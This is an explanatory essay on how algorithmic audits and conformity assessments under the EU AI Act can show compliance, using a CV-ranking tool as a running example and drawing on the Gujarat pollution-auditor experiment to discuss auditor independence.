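# Algorithmic audits as evidence of compliance with European AI rules: what they can and cannot establish

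## What an audit is and what the AI Act requires companies to prove

An audit is a documented examination that compares evidence about an organisation or a system with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion. The practice is oldest in accounting, where auditors check a company's books against accounting rules, and it has long been routine in information security. An algorithmic audit applies the same method to software that makes or influences decisions about people, such as by scoring credit applicants or shortlisting job candidates. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It will require companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses to show that those systems meet rules on bias, risk management and transparency, and audits are one of the main ways to do so.

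Software that ranks job applicants is a typical case. It compares each CV with a job description or with records of earlier hires, scores the applicant, and shows the recruiter a list with the best matches on top. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its guidance on the Act, describes almost exactly this product and classes it as "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. The tool stays in that category even if recruiters may overrule the ranking. The Commission reasons that the scores are still a primary input to the decision and could push applicants of one gender, or applicants with disabilities, down the list or off it.

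### The parts of an audit

An audit has an object, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Suppose an auditor examines the ranking tool (the numbers here are invented). Her object is version 4.2, set up for sales jobs in Germany. Her criterion is that average scores for equally qualified men and women should be no more than two points apart. Her evidence is the tool's scores for a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name. The average gap is 0.6 points, so she concludes that the tool met the criterion.

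Each of those choices limits the conclusion. It does not cover version 4.3, which the vendor may have released while she was writing her report, or nursing jobs in Spain, or discrimination by age. A CV can reveal a person's sex in ways other than the first name, so her evidence is partial even on the question she asked. Someone who thinks two points is too generous a limit can accept all her measurements and still reject the result. A buyer who sees only the words "audited for bias" cannot check any of these limitations.

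The academic literature uses a similar but looser definition. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021), a study of the Act's first draft, defines auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles, regulations and norms. The entity can be a person, a unit of an organisation or a technical system. An earlier definition, by Miles Brundage and colleagues in 2020, covered only organisations. Mökander and colleagues widened it because the draft Act combined rules about companies' conduct with rules about the technical properties of their products, and an audit against one set of rules cannot replace an audit against the other.

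An auditor of an AI system can examine the company's procedures, such as whether the vendor of the ranking tool has a routine for reviewing complaints, whether anyone followed it last spring, and who signs off a new version. She can examine documents about the system, such as the description of its training data and the reports of the vendor's own tests. Or she can conduct a behavioural audit, in which she gives the system inputs and analyses its outputs.

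It is easy to mistake evidence about one object of an audit for evidence about another. A company with exemplary procedures can still ship a biased tool if those procedures don't check for that bias. Even a complete and accurate file describes only the version of the tool that existed when an engineer wrote it. Good test results don't show whether the company would notice a problem with next month's update. An auditor who has examined only procedures, however carefully, doesn't have the evidence to sign a statement about the tool's behaviour.

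### Who carries it out

Auditors also classify audits by the examiner's relation to the organisation being examined. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, using its own staff or a consultant acting on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a party with a stake in the organisation, usually a customer, examines it. For example, an employer considering buying the ranking tool might send its own specialist to the vendor. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both parties, such as a certification company or a public authority.

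These labels describe only the auditor's position relative to the vendor, not who pays for the audit. A vendor's engineers may know exactly where the ranking tool is weak but have strong reasons to leave that out of the report. An outside body may have no stake in the result but also no access to the code.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act divides obligations between two main parties, the provider and the deployer. Under its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system professionally. In the hiring case, the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider bears most of the obligations that an audit might have to prove were met.

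A third term, "intended purpose", means the use the provider intends for the system, as stated in the instructions, the technical documentation and even the sales material. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on this purpose. The standard it has to meet also depends partly on it, because the Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The provider therefore sets part of the standard. A vendor that markets its tool for "shortlisting applicants for office jobs" sets itself a narrower test than one that promises to find the best person for any role.

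The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product covered by the European product safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI in surgical robots. The second applies when the system is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment. The ranking tool is high-risk under Annex III.

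A system listed in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves on work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Among recruitment tools, the European Commission treats as exempt software that schedules interviews and software that checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". A ranking tool does not qualify, because it influences who gets an interview. It will usually also involve profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

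The provider makes this classification itself. If it decides that its system is not high-risk, it must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to authorities on request. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on these questions by 2 February 2026, but in September its page on *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still listed them as a draft. A provider can thus avoid the high-risk requirements through its own interpretation of the rules. An audit of the ranking tool that starts from those requirements skips the classification step, where a less scrupulous vendor would have avoided them.

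### What the provider has to prove

The provider of a high-risk AI system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and run a quality management system under Article 17. The last column below shows where an auditor would mainly look, though several articles could fit under more than one heading.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must have | Main object of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | A continuous process for finding, evaluating and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Procedures |
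| 10 | Data | Training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and practices for detecting and correcting bias | Documents, and the data themselves |
| 11 | Technical documentation | A file that demonstrates compliance with the other requirements | Documents |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Automatic logging of events while the system runs | Behaviour |
| 13 | Transparency | Output that deployers can interpret, with instructions for use | Documents |
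| 14 | Human oversight | A design that lets people supervise the system effectively | Behaviour, with people in the loop |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An appropriate level of each, held throughout the system's life | Behaviour |
| 17 | Quality management | Written policies and procedures for complying with the Act | Procedures |

The vendor of the ranking tool will want to make broad claims to customers, regulators and perhaps a court, and is unlikely to advertise compliance article by article. Three of these claims deserve close attention: that the tool does not discriminate, that its risks are managed, and that its users are properly informed.

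The claim that the tool does not discriminate concerns its behaviour and goes further than the Act requires. Article 10 obliges the provider to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A vendor can follow such practices in good faith and still sell a tool that treats older applicants worse. Equality law prohibits the discrimination itself, so proof of compliance with Article 10 is at best indirect support for the vendor's claim.

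The claim that the tool's risks are managed is closer to the wording of the law, but that wording is loose. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and keep doing so for as long as the system exists. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. Providers must also test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, but the article sets neither, so an auditor has to find her criteria elsewhere. Harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to provide them. By October 2026 those bodies had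 published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service keeps up to date.

For users, meaning the employer and its staff, Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. An auditor can establish much of this by reviewing documents. Comprehensibility is harder to establish because it depends on the recruiters, some of whom may not read the instructions. The duties to inform rejected applicants are separate and fall largely on the employer.

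### Conformity assessment, and the missing word "audit"

The Act calls the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements a conformity assessment. It rarely uses the word "audit". Mökander and colleagues found only a few explicit uses in the 2021 proposal, most of them in the annexes. In one, notified bodies, the independent organisations that member states designate to assess certain systems, were to carry out periodic audits of a provider's quality management. The 2026 amendments added another use by allowing the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, to appoint independent external auditors to help it monitor the systems under its direct authority. These are chiefly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms.

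Mökander and colleagues nonetheless read the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, "albeit in other words". Conformity assessment compares an AI system with legal requirements before it reaches the market, and post-market monitoring obliges the provider to collect and analyse evidence about how the system performs afterwards. Both fit their definition of an audit, and both are in the adopted law. They argue that these mechanisms, together with the roles of companies, national authorities and Union bodies, amount to an auditing system.

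This reading is fair, but it depends on a broad definition of an audit. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that providers of most systems on the Annex III list, including recruitment tools, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without a notified body. That is still an audit under the definition used by Mökander and colleagues. Someone who reserves the word for work by an independent examiner, as is usual for company accounts, would have to conclude that the ranking tool can go on sale without an audit. Mökander and colleagues recognised this problem. They urged the legislator, among other changes, to strengthen institutional safeguards for assessments based on internal checks and to translate vague concepts into verifiable criteria. Five years later, Article 9 still contains the vague phrase "judged to be acceptable".

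The broad reading is useful because it treats conformity assessment as a first-party audit. One can then examine it like any other audit, by asking what was audited, where the criteria came from, how strong the evidence was, and whether the conclusion goes beyond that evidence.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Providers of Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and providers of AI in Annex I products until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament adopted its position on the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The regulation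 is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The legislators explained in the preamble that they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. If the rules had started on time, companies would have faced high costs with little guidance.

Under the European Union's amended rules, a provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the duties begin can keep selling further units without any assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could in principle stay outside the regime for years. But hiring software changes often, and a vendor that rebuilds its model will probably trigger the full set of requirements. Courts will probably have to decide how much retraining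 counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

As of December 2026, no vendor of a ranking tool has had to complete a conformity assessment under the Act. Some may be rehearsing, but there is no body of results from which to measure how often such assessments miss a fault, or how often an authority that rechecks them disagrees. Evidence on how audits perform has to come from comparable regimes, such as the yearly audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online services, and from older fields where researchers have compared auditors' reports with actual conditions. The comparison is strongest on matters that have little to do with AI law, such as how auditors behave towards a client who pays them. It is weakest on criteria, because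 an inspector can check a factory's emissions against a numerical legal limit, but nobody has yet set one for the residual risk of a hiring tool.

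## Self-assessment and notified-body assessment, step by step

The AI Act contains two conformity assessment procedures of its own. Under Annex VI, which applies to the ranking tool, the provider assesses its own system, a procedure the Act calls internal control. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the system, with access to data, premises and sometimes the model itself. Comparing the two therefore shows how much evidence a self-assessment can omit.

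### Internal control under Annex VI

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, Springlex's copy of the official text, is a few sentences long and contains three checks, all of which the provider carries out.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. The evidence is its written policies and procedures, for example on who approves a new version, how staff handle training data and how they report serious incidents. The conclusion concerns the company, not the product. Annex VI does not specify how much proof the provider needs that its staff follow the procedures.

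Next the provider examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The provider therefore judges the system from documentation it wrote itself to demonstrate compliance. Annex VI does not call for new tests, and earlier tests count only through the dated and signed reports that Annex IV requires in the documentation. Any weakness in those tests carries over into the assessment. The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, breaks the assessment into questions about each requirement, such as whether a risk management system is in place and whether the data sets were of high quality.

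Finally, the provider verifies that the design and development process and the post-market monitoring are consistent with the documentation. This is the only step in which Annex VI requires the provider to compare the documentation with something outside it. The provider uses whatever records the development team kept, such as code repositories, training logs and minutes of design meetings, to establish that the documentation accurately describes how the team built the system. Monitoring has not started before the first sale, so for a new product the provider can check little more than the monitoring plan. The European Union's 2026 amendments oblige the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for such plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

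Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool gives the job to its compliance manager (the details are invented). She compares the company handbook with Article 17, finds no procedure for reporting serious incidents, and has one written. The file includes a paired-CV test whose result is within the vendor's limit, and she accepts it as evidence of bias testing. She and an engineer then compare the file with the training logs. The logs show that the team retrained the model in March on newer hiring records, but the file still describes January's data, so they correct the file and repeat the test.

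The procedure has removed two defects. A diligent manager might also ask whether the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, who are more often women, but Annex VI does not require her to run a test that the file lacks.

It also does not specify who does the checking, so the engineer who built the ranking model may assess it too. The provider does not have to send its findings to an authority, although authorities can demand the documentation later.

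The assessment also happens only once, unless the tool is substantially modified. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that Annex VI has no counterpart to the follow-up surveillance in Annex VII. They consider such surveillance essential because it becomes clear only over time whether a company follows its own procedures and whether a system that keeps learning still meets the requirements. All four work at the German Accreditation Body, which vets outside assessors, so their preference for outside assessment is unsurprising, but the gap is plain from the text of the two annexes. The vendor must monitor its tool after the sale, but nobody has to come back to check its quality management.

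Under the amended Article 11 of the EU's AI Act, small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", the next size up, may supply their technical documentation in a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to draw up. Small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management, though under Article 17 providers of every size must still apply the rigour that compliance requires. Both concessions depend on the size of the company, not the number of people its system affects, so a start-up with thirty employees could use them for a tool that scores millions of applicants.

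### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

The notified body examines the same two things, the quality management system and the technical documentation, but it also has powers to investigate beyond the documents. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page begins with the provider's application, which contains the quality management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover, the technical documentation for each system, and a description of how the provider keeps its quality management effective. The provider chooses the notified body and must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor.

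The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and sends the provider its conclusions with reasons. From then on, the provider must report any change it intends to make to the approved system, and the notified body decides whether the approval still holds or whether it needs to reassess.

The provider submits a further application for the AI system itself, with the technical documentation. For a camera system that recognises banned visitors at a football stadium by their faces, the notified body starts with the same kind of file that the compliance manager read under Annex VI. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate by remote connection. It could then count how many older women or dark-skinned men appear in the data instead of relying on the provider's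 summary. The count would support a conclusion about the quality of the data, but it would not establish how often the system mistakes an innocent visitor for a banned one.

The notified body needs tests to find that out. It may require the provider to supply further evidence or run further tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It could, for example, send volunteers past the cameras in rain and under floodlights and count the false matches, which would make the assessment a behavioural audit. But Annex VII prescribes neither the type nor the number of tests, and a notified body satisfied with the provider's results need not run any, so a certificate does not prove that anyone outside the company has tested the system.

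The notified body can also obtain white-box access, meaning that it can inspect a model's parameters and internal workings as well as query it. To do so, it must make a reasoned request, the access must be necessary, and it must first have exhausted "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient. Union law on intellectual property and trade secrets continues to apply. Annex VII does not define which means are reasonable, and a provider with a valuable model has a strong incentive to argue that another test would be enough. These restrictions may not matter much for the stadium system, since error rates on a well-chosen set of faces provide most of the evidence needed. They matter more where a fault appears only on rare inputs that a tester is unlikely to try.

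If the notified body concludes that the system meets the requirements, it issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and gives the conclusions and any conditions. Otherwise the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, which for a large model could cost far more than the assessment. After certification, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment.

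The notified body then carries out periodic audits to make sure that the provider keeps to its approved quality management system. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits. The notified body may visit the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and it must give the provider an audit report. It may also run additional tests on the certified product, but it doesn't have to. A clean report is therefore evidence about the provider's conduct since the previous audit, and about the product only if the auditors tested it.

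A draft European standard, prEN 18285, is supposed to make these assessments more consistent. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, describes it as a framework with assessment phases, types of evidence for each requirement of the Act, and a division of roles between provider and assessor. A 2024 technical report from the European standards bodies had already named some of the difficulties, including data quality, the choice of metrics and turning defined terms into something an assessor can check, according to its catalogue page, iTeh's *Artificial Intelligence*. A common list of evidence would help, but two notified bodies could still disagree on whether the same error rate is acceptable.

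### Who may assess themselves

Neither procedure applies if a provider has used Article 6(3) to classify a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk. The provider relies on its own account of what the system does to conclude that no conformity assessment is needed. Suppose the vendor relabelled its ranking tool a "CV organiser" and argued that it merely prepares the recruiter's own assessment. The argument should fail because the tool profiles applicants, but nobody would have to examine the argument before the sale.

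The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form for systems that providers exempt in this way. The provider no longer has to enter a summary of its grounds or a list of the countries where it sells the system. The EU database still shows outsiders which exemption the provider relies on, but not the provider's reasons. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to doubt the classification can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

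For systems that are high-risk, Article 43 assigns the procedure:

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement | Annex VI | The provider |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has fully applied the relevant standards | Annex VI or VII | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
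| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the product's own sector law, with additions from the AI Act | Usually a notified body |

Article 43 requires the vendor of the ranking tool to use internal control, so the vendor cannot obtain an Annex VII certificate even if it wants an outside assessment to show its customers. It can hire a private auditor, but that auditor's report has no special status under the Act.

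Biometric systems here include remote identification, sorting people into categories by their biometric traits, and emotion recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have covered the system's requirements by applying harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt instead. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, the provider must use the notified-body assessment in Annex VII. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

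So far the Commission has cited only EN 18286, the standard on quality management. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Following EN 18286 does not allow biometric providers to assess themselves. The standard covers quality management, which is the subject of Article 17, in Section 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 43 refers to standards for the requirements in Section 2, which contains Articles 9 to 15. If the duties began tomorrow, a maker of emotion-recognition software that fully followed EN 18286 would still need an outside assessor, as would every other biometric provider.

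This may change before the duties begin. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies, describes EN 18286 as part of a broader suite of standards. Once the Commission has cited standards for all of Section 2, a biometric provider that applies them in full can skip the notified body. Compulsory outside assessment is therefore, in effect, a stopgap for missing standards, and the Act will then not require it of any provider on the Annex III list, as long as those with biometric systems follow the standards.

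### AI inside products

A high-risk system that belongs to a product goes through the assessment that the product's sector law requires. The new Article 43(3) of the EU AI Act makes the requirements of Section 2 part of that assessment. It also adds an examination of the quality management system, periodic audits, and the notified body's powers over data, tests and models.

These additions address a criticism that Jacobs and colleagues made before the legislators settled the final text. Under the original Act, some sector procedures would have covered the product without the organisation behind it, even though a single inspection cannot show how a company will manage a system whose behaviour changes. The Commission's proposal added the quality management system but removed the powers over documentation and tests. In sectors that rely on quality assurance alone, an assessor could then have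 approved the company without examining its AI. The adopted version includes both the quality management system and the powers over documentation and tests.

Another of their objections still stands after the 2026 changes to Article 6. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product must undergo outside assessment, and medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from that requirement. Custom-made diagnostic software can therefore escape the high-risk rules even if its errors could kill a patient.

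Some sector laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the new article allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering everything in Section 2. Because standards are missing, these manufacturers are also more likely to need a notified body. A system that is part of such a product and also appears in Annex III follows the sector procedure. Machinery left this regime in July 2026, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

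### The supply of notified bodies

Recital 126 in the Act's preamble lists independence, competence, freedom from conflicts of interest and suitable cybersecurity among the conditions for becoming a notified body (reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 126*). Article 35 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of these bodies and the work each may do (reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*).

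It is unclear how many bodies the member states have designated under the AI Act so far. In the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, the legislators acknowledged that national frameworks for conformity assessment were late. A document on IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments exchange papers, lists the designation procedure as one of the subjects of planned guidelines.

The European Union's amendments are meant to speed up designation. A body that wants to work under both the AI Act and a sector law can submit a single application and undergo a single assessment, if the sector law provides for such a procedure. Bodies already designated under a sector law may assess the AI in products covered by that law before they are designated under the AI Act, as long as the earlier procedure covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the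 AI Act by 28 January 2028.

According to the preamble, the interim power lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire in January 2028. The duties for AI in products begin about six months later, on 2 August 2028, so on that reading the power helps only manufacturers who seek an assessment early. However, the article itself sets a deadline for applications and does not expressly end the power, so a body still waiting for its designation could argue that it may keep using it.

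The amendments also added Annex XIV, a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess. Some codes cover product laws, three cover kinds of biometric system, and others cover technologies, such as systems that process images, generative AI or "agentic AI". A body with expertise in toys, or even image recognition, does not automatically qualify to assess a generative system. Biometrics is the only use listed in Annex III that has its own codes, so recruitment, for example, has none.

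The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office responsible for assessing, before sale, the high-risk systems that it supervises and that require outside assessment. In practice, these will mostly be biometric systems. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can withdraw the work from one that performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission assigns the work, which may affect how strict the body is. The AI Office would also supervise a ranking tool built on its vendor's own language model, but the vendor would still assess the tool itself under Annex VI.

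### What the result is worth in law

At the end of both of the Act's procedures, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, stating that the system meets the requirements of Section 2 and taking responsibility for its compliance. The provider then applies the CE marking, which shows that a product may be sold throughout the Union. For software, the marking can be digital. The provider must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

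If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, Article 48 requires its identification number beside the CE marking. The ranking tool will have no number because no notified body will assess it. An employer who sees the marking therefore has only the vendor's word that the tool complies, backed by the threat of a fine.

Jacobs and colleagues warn that the marking does not protect the vendor against product liability either. They also say that, in many cases, a completed assessment does not justify concluding that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

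Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate is valid for up to four years for systems on the Annex III list and five for AI in products. The provider can have it extended after a reassessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a set deadline. The provider can appeal. The vendor of the ranking tool has no certificate, and its declaration has no expiry date. Unless the vendor substantially modifies the tool, the original assessment stands until an authority reviews it.

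An equality body could prompt that interest. The amended Article 77 entitles public bodies that enforce fundamental rights to obtain the documentation they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider if necessary. An outside reader with a reason to look for gaps could then see a file that only the vendor's staff had read.

Article 82 covers systems that meet every requirement of the Act but are still unsafe. Suppose the market surveillance authority evaluates the ranking tool and finds no breach of the Act. The vendor has identified the foreseeable risks, tested for bias and documented its work. But the authority also finds that in nursing jobs the tool ranks women who have taken career breaks very low. After consulting the relevant rights body, it can conclude that the tool complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental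 rights, and it must then require measures to remove that risk. The member state informs the Commission, which decides whether the order was justified. Meanwhile the vendor must correct the tool everywhere in the Union where it has sold it, even though its declaration of conformity is true.

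## How independence affects what auditors report

Two weeks before launch, an auditor might find that the ranking tool marks down applicants with career breaks. She may hesitate to report this if she is the vendor's compliance manager, because her employer wants the launch to go ahead, or if she works for an outside firm, because the vendor can hire another firm next year. A university researcher would not have these worries, but she would probably not have seen the tool before launch.

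### Employees, contractors and outsiders

The usual labels are a poor guide to these differences, because writers disagree about what a "third party" is. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contract with the developer, such as universities, newsrooms and regulators, and calls a paid audit firm a second party. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, counts accredited assessment bodies as third parties too, provided no dependency compromises their impartiality. It is easier to check whether an auditor has a contract with the developer than whether the auditor counts as a third party.

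| | Employee of the company | Auditor under contract | Outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, data and colleagues, from the design stage on | What the contract or the law makes the company show | Often only the public version and published documents |
| Knowledge of the system | Deep, but she may share the team's assumptions | Moderate, with other clients' systems to compare | Thin on the code, sometimes deep on the people it affects |
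| Incentive to report bad news | Weak if a launch or a promotion depends on the result | Weak if the client can replace her | Strong |
| Freedom to publish | Little | What the client permits, unless a law requires publication | Wide |

No type of auditor in the table is best on every row. Outsiders have a strong incentive to report faults, and a newspaper that tests the ranking tool and finds none has no story, so published outside audits probably exaggerate how often such tools fail.

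In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues made the first full case for internal audits. They pointed out that outside investigators usually examine a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people and its faults may be hard to trace. They proposed auditing systems during development, with documents at each stage that a reviewer can check before launch. An internal auditor of the ranking tool could notice at the design stage that "months without a job" lowers the score and have an engineer remove it, while an outside researcher might find the same fault only after the tool had ranked a million applicants.

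In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and other colleagues argued for outside auditors, drawing on audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that requiring audits would not be enough to make developers accountable, because accountability depends heavily on how the audit system gives outsiders access and protects their independence. This complements the 2020 paper, since an internal audit can improve a product without giving anyone outside the company a reason to believe its results.

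Berendt and colleagues go further and want compulsory outside audits for all high-risk systems, before and after sale. They ask the German government to press for a delegated act, through which the Commission could move recruitment, credit scoring and the other uses that providers now assess themselves to the notified-body procedure. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could earn money from such a rule.

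They argue that internal checks neither found nor disclosed the harm done by Rotterdam's welfare fraud system, whose bias journalists exposed, or by the screening software of the American company Workday. Rotterdam is a fair example, but they overstate the Workday case. The court decision they cite let an age discrimination claim proceed as a collective action and did not establish that the software discriminates.

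Opponents of compulsory outside audits object to the cost, the risk to trade secrets and the shortage of people able to do the work. The AI Act's legislators raised a version of the last objection when they explained in recital 125 that they had limited outside assessment in the Act's first phase because existing certifiers' experience was in product safety. The shortage is a reason to phase in the requirement but a poor reason to omit it permanently, since few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them. The risk to trade secrets is a weaker objection to audits by notified bodies, which owe their clients confidentiality by law, than to audits by journalists or campaigners. The Digital Services Act addresses that risk for researchers by having public authorities vet them before a platform must share data. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the AI Act for offering researchers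 no equivalent. On cost, the work of pollution auditors in an Indian state showed that a cheap audit can be worthless.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor. It reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they choose and pay. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

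The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples they reported.

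The researchers divided 473 plants at random, 233 into a reformed system and 240 into a control group that kept the old one. In the reformed system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings, without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
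- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at control plants, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a component of smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, which was low enough to pass but not so low as to look odd. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

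Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely reported compliance, and the reform reduced such reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors in the reformed system still put 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

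About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

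The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot establish how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised the bonus. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### How far the result carries over to AI

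Duflo and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they believe every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest. In every such market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. Credit ratings are a useful second case because a rating is a judgment rather than a measurement, and auditors who make judgments can be generous to a client without inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

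Rechecking depends on measuring the same thing twice, which is easier for some AI tests than for smoke. If the vendor has kept version 4.2 of the ranking tool, a second auditor can run the same thousand pairs of CVs through it and should get nearly the same average gap. But a recheck cannot settle whether the tool's remaining risks are "acceptable", and an accuracy bonus on that question would reward auditors for guessing what the rechecker thinks.

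Gujarat's auditors falsified readings that the rules required them to take. An AI auditor can please the client more safely by choosing tests that the system will pass and reporting the results accurately. Repeating those tests would confirm every figure. A rechecker would have to run different tests to catch her, and would then need some authority to say which tests an adequate audit includes.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where auditors wanted more plants than were available and each visit took about a day. Learning how a large AI system works takes longer, and if the list of eligible auditors is short, some of them will have sold consulting to the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must first learn the client's business, as in financial auditing.

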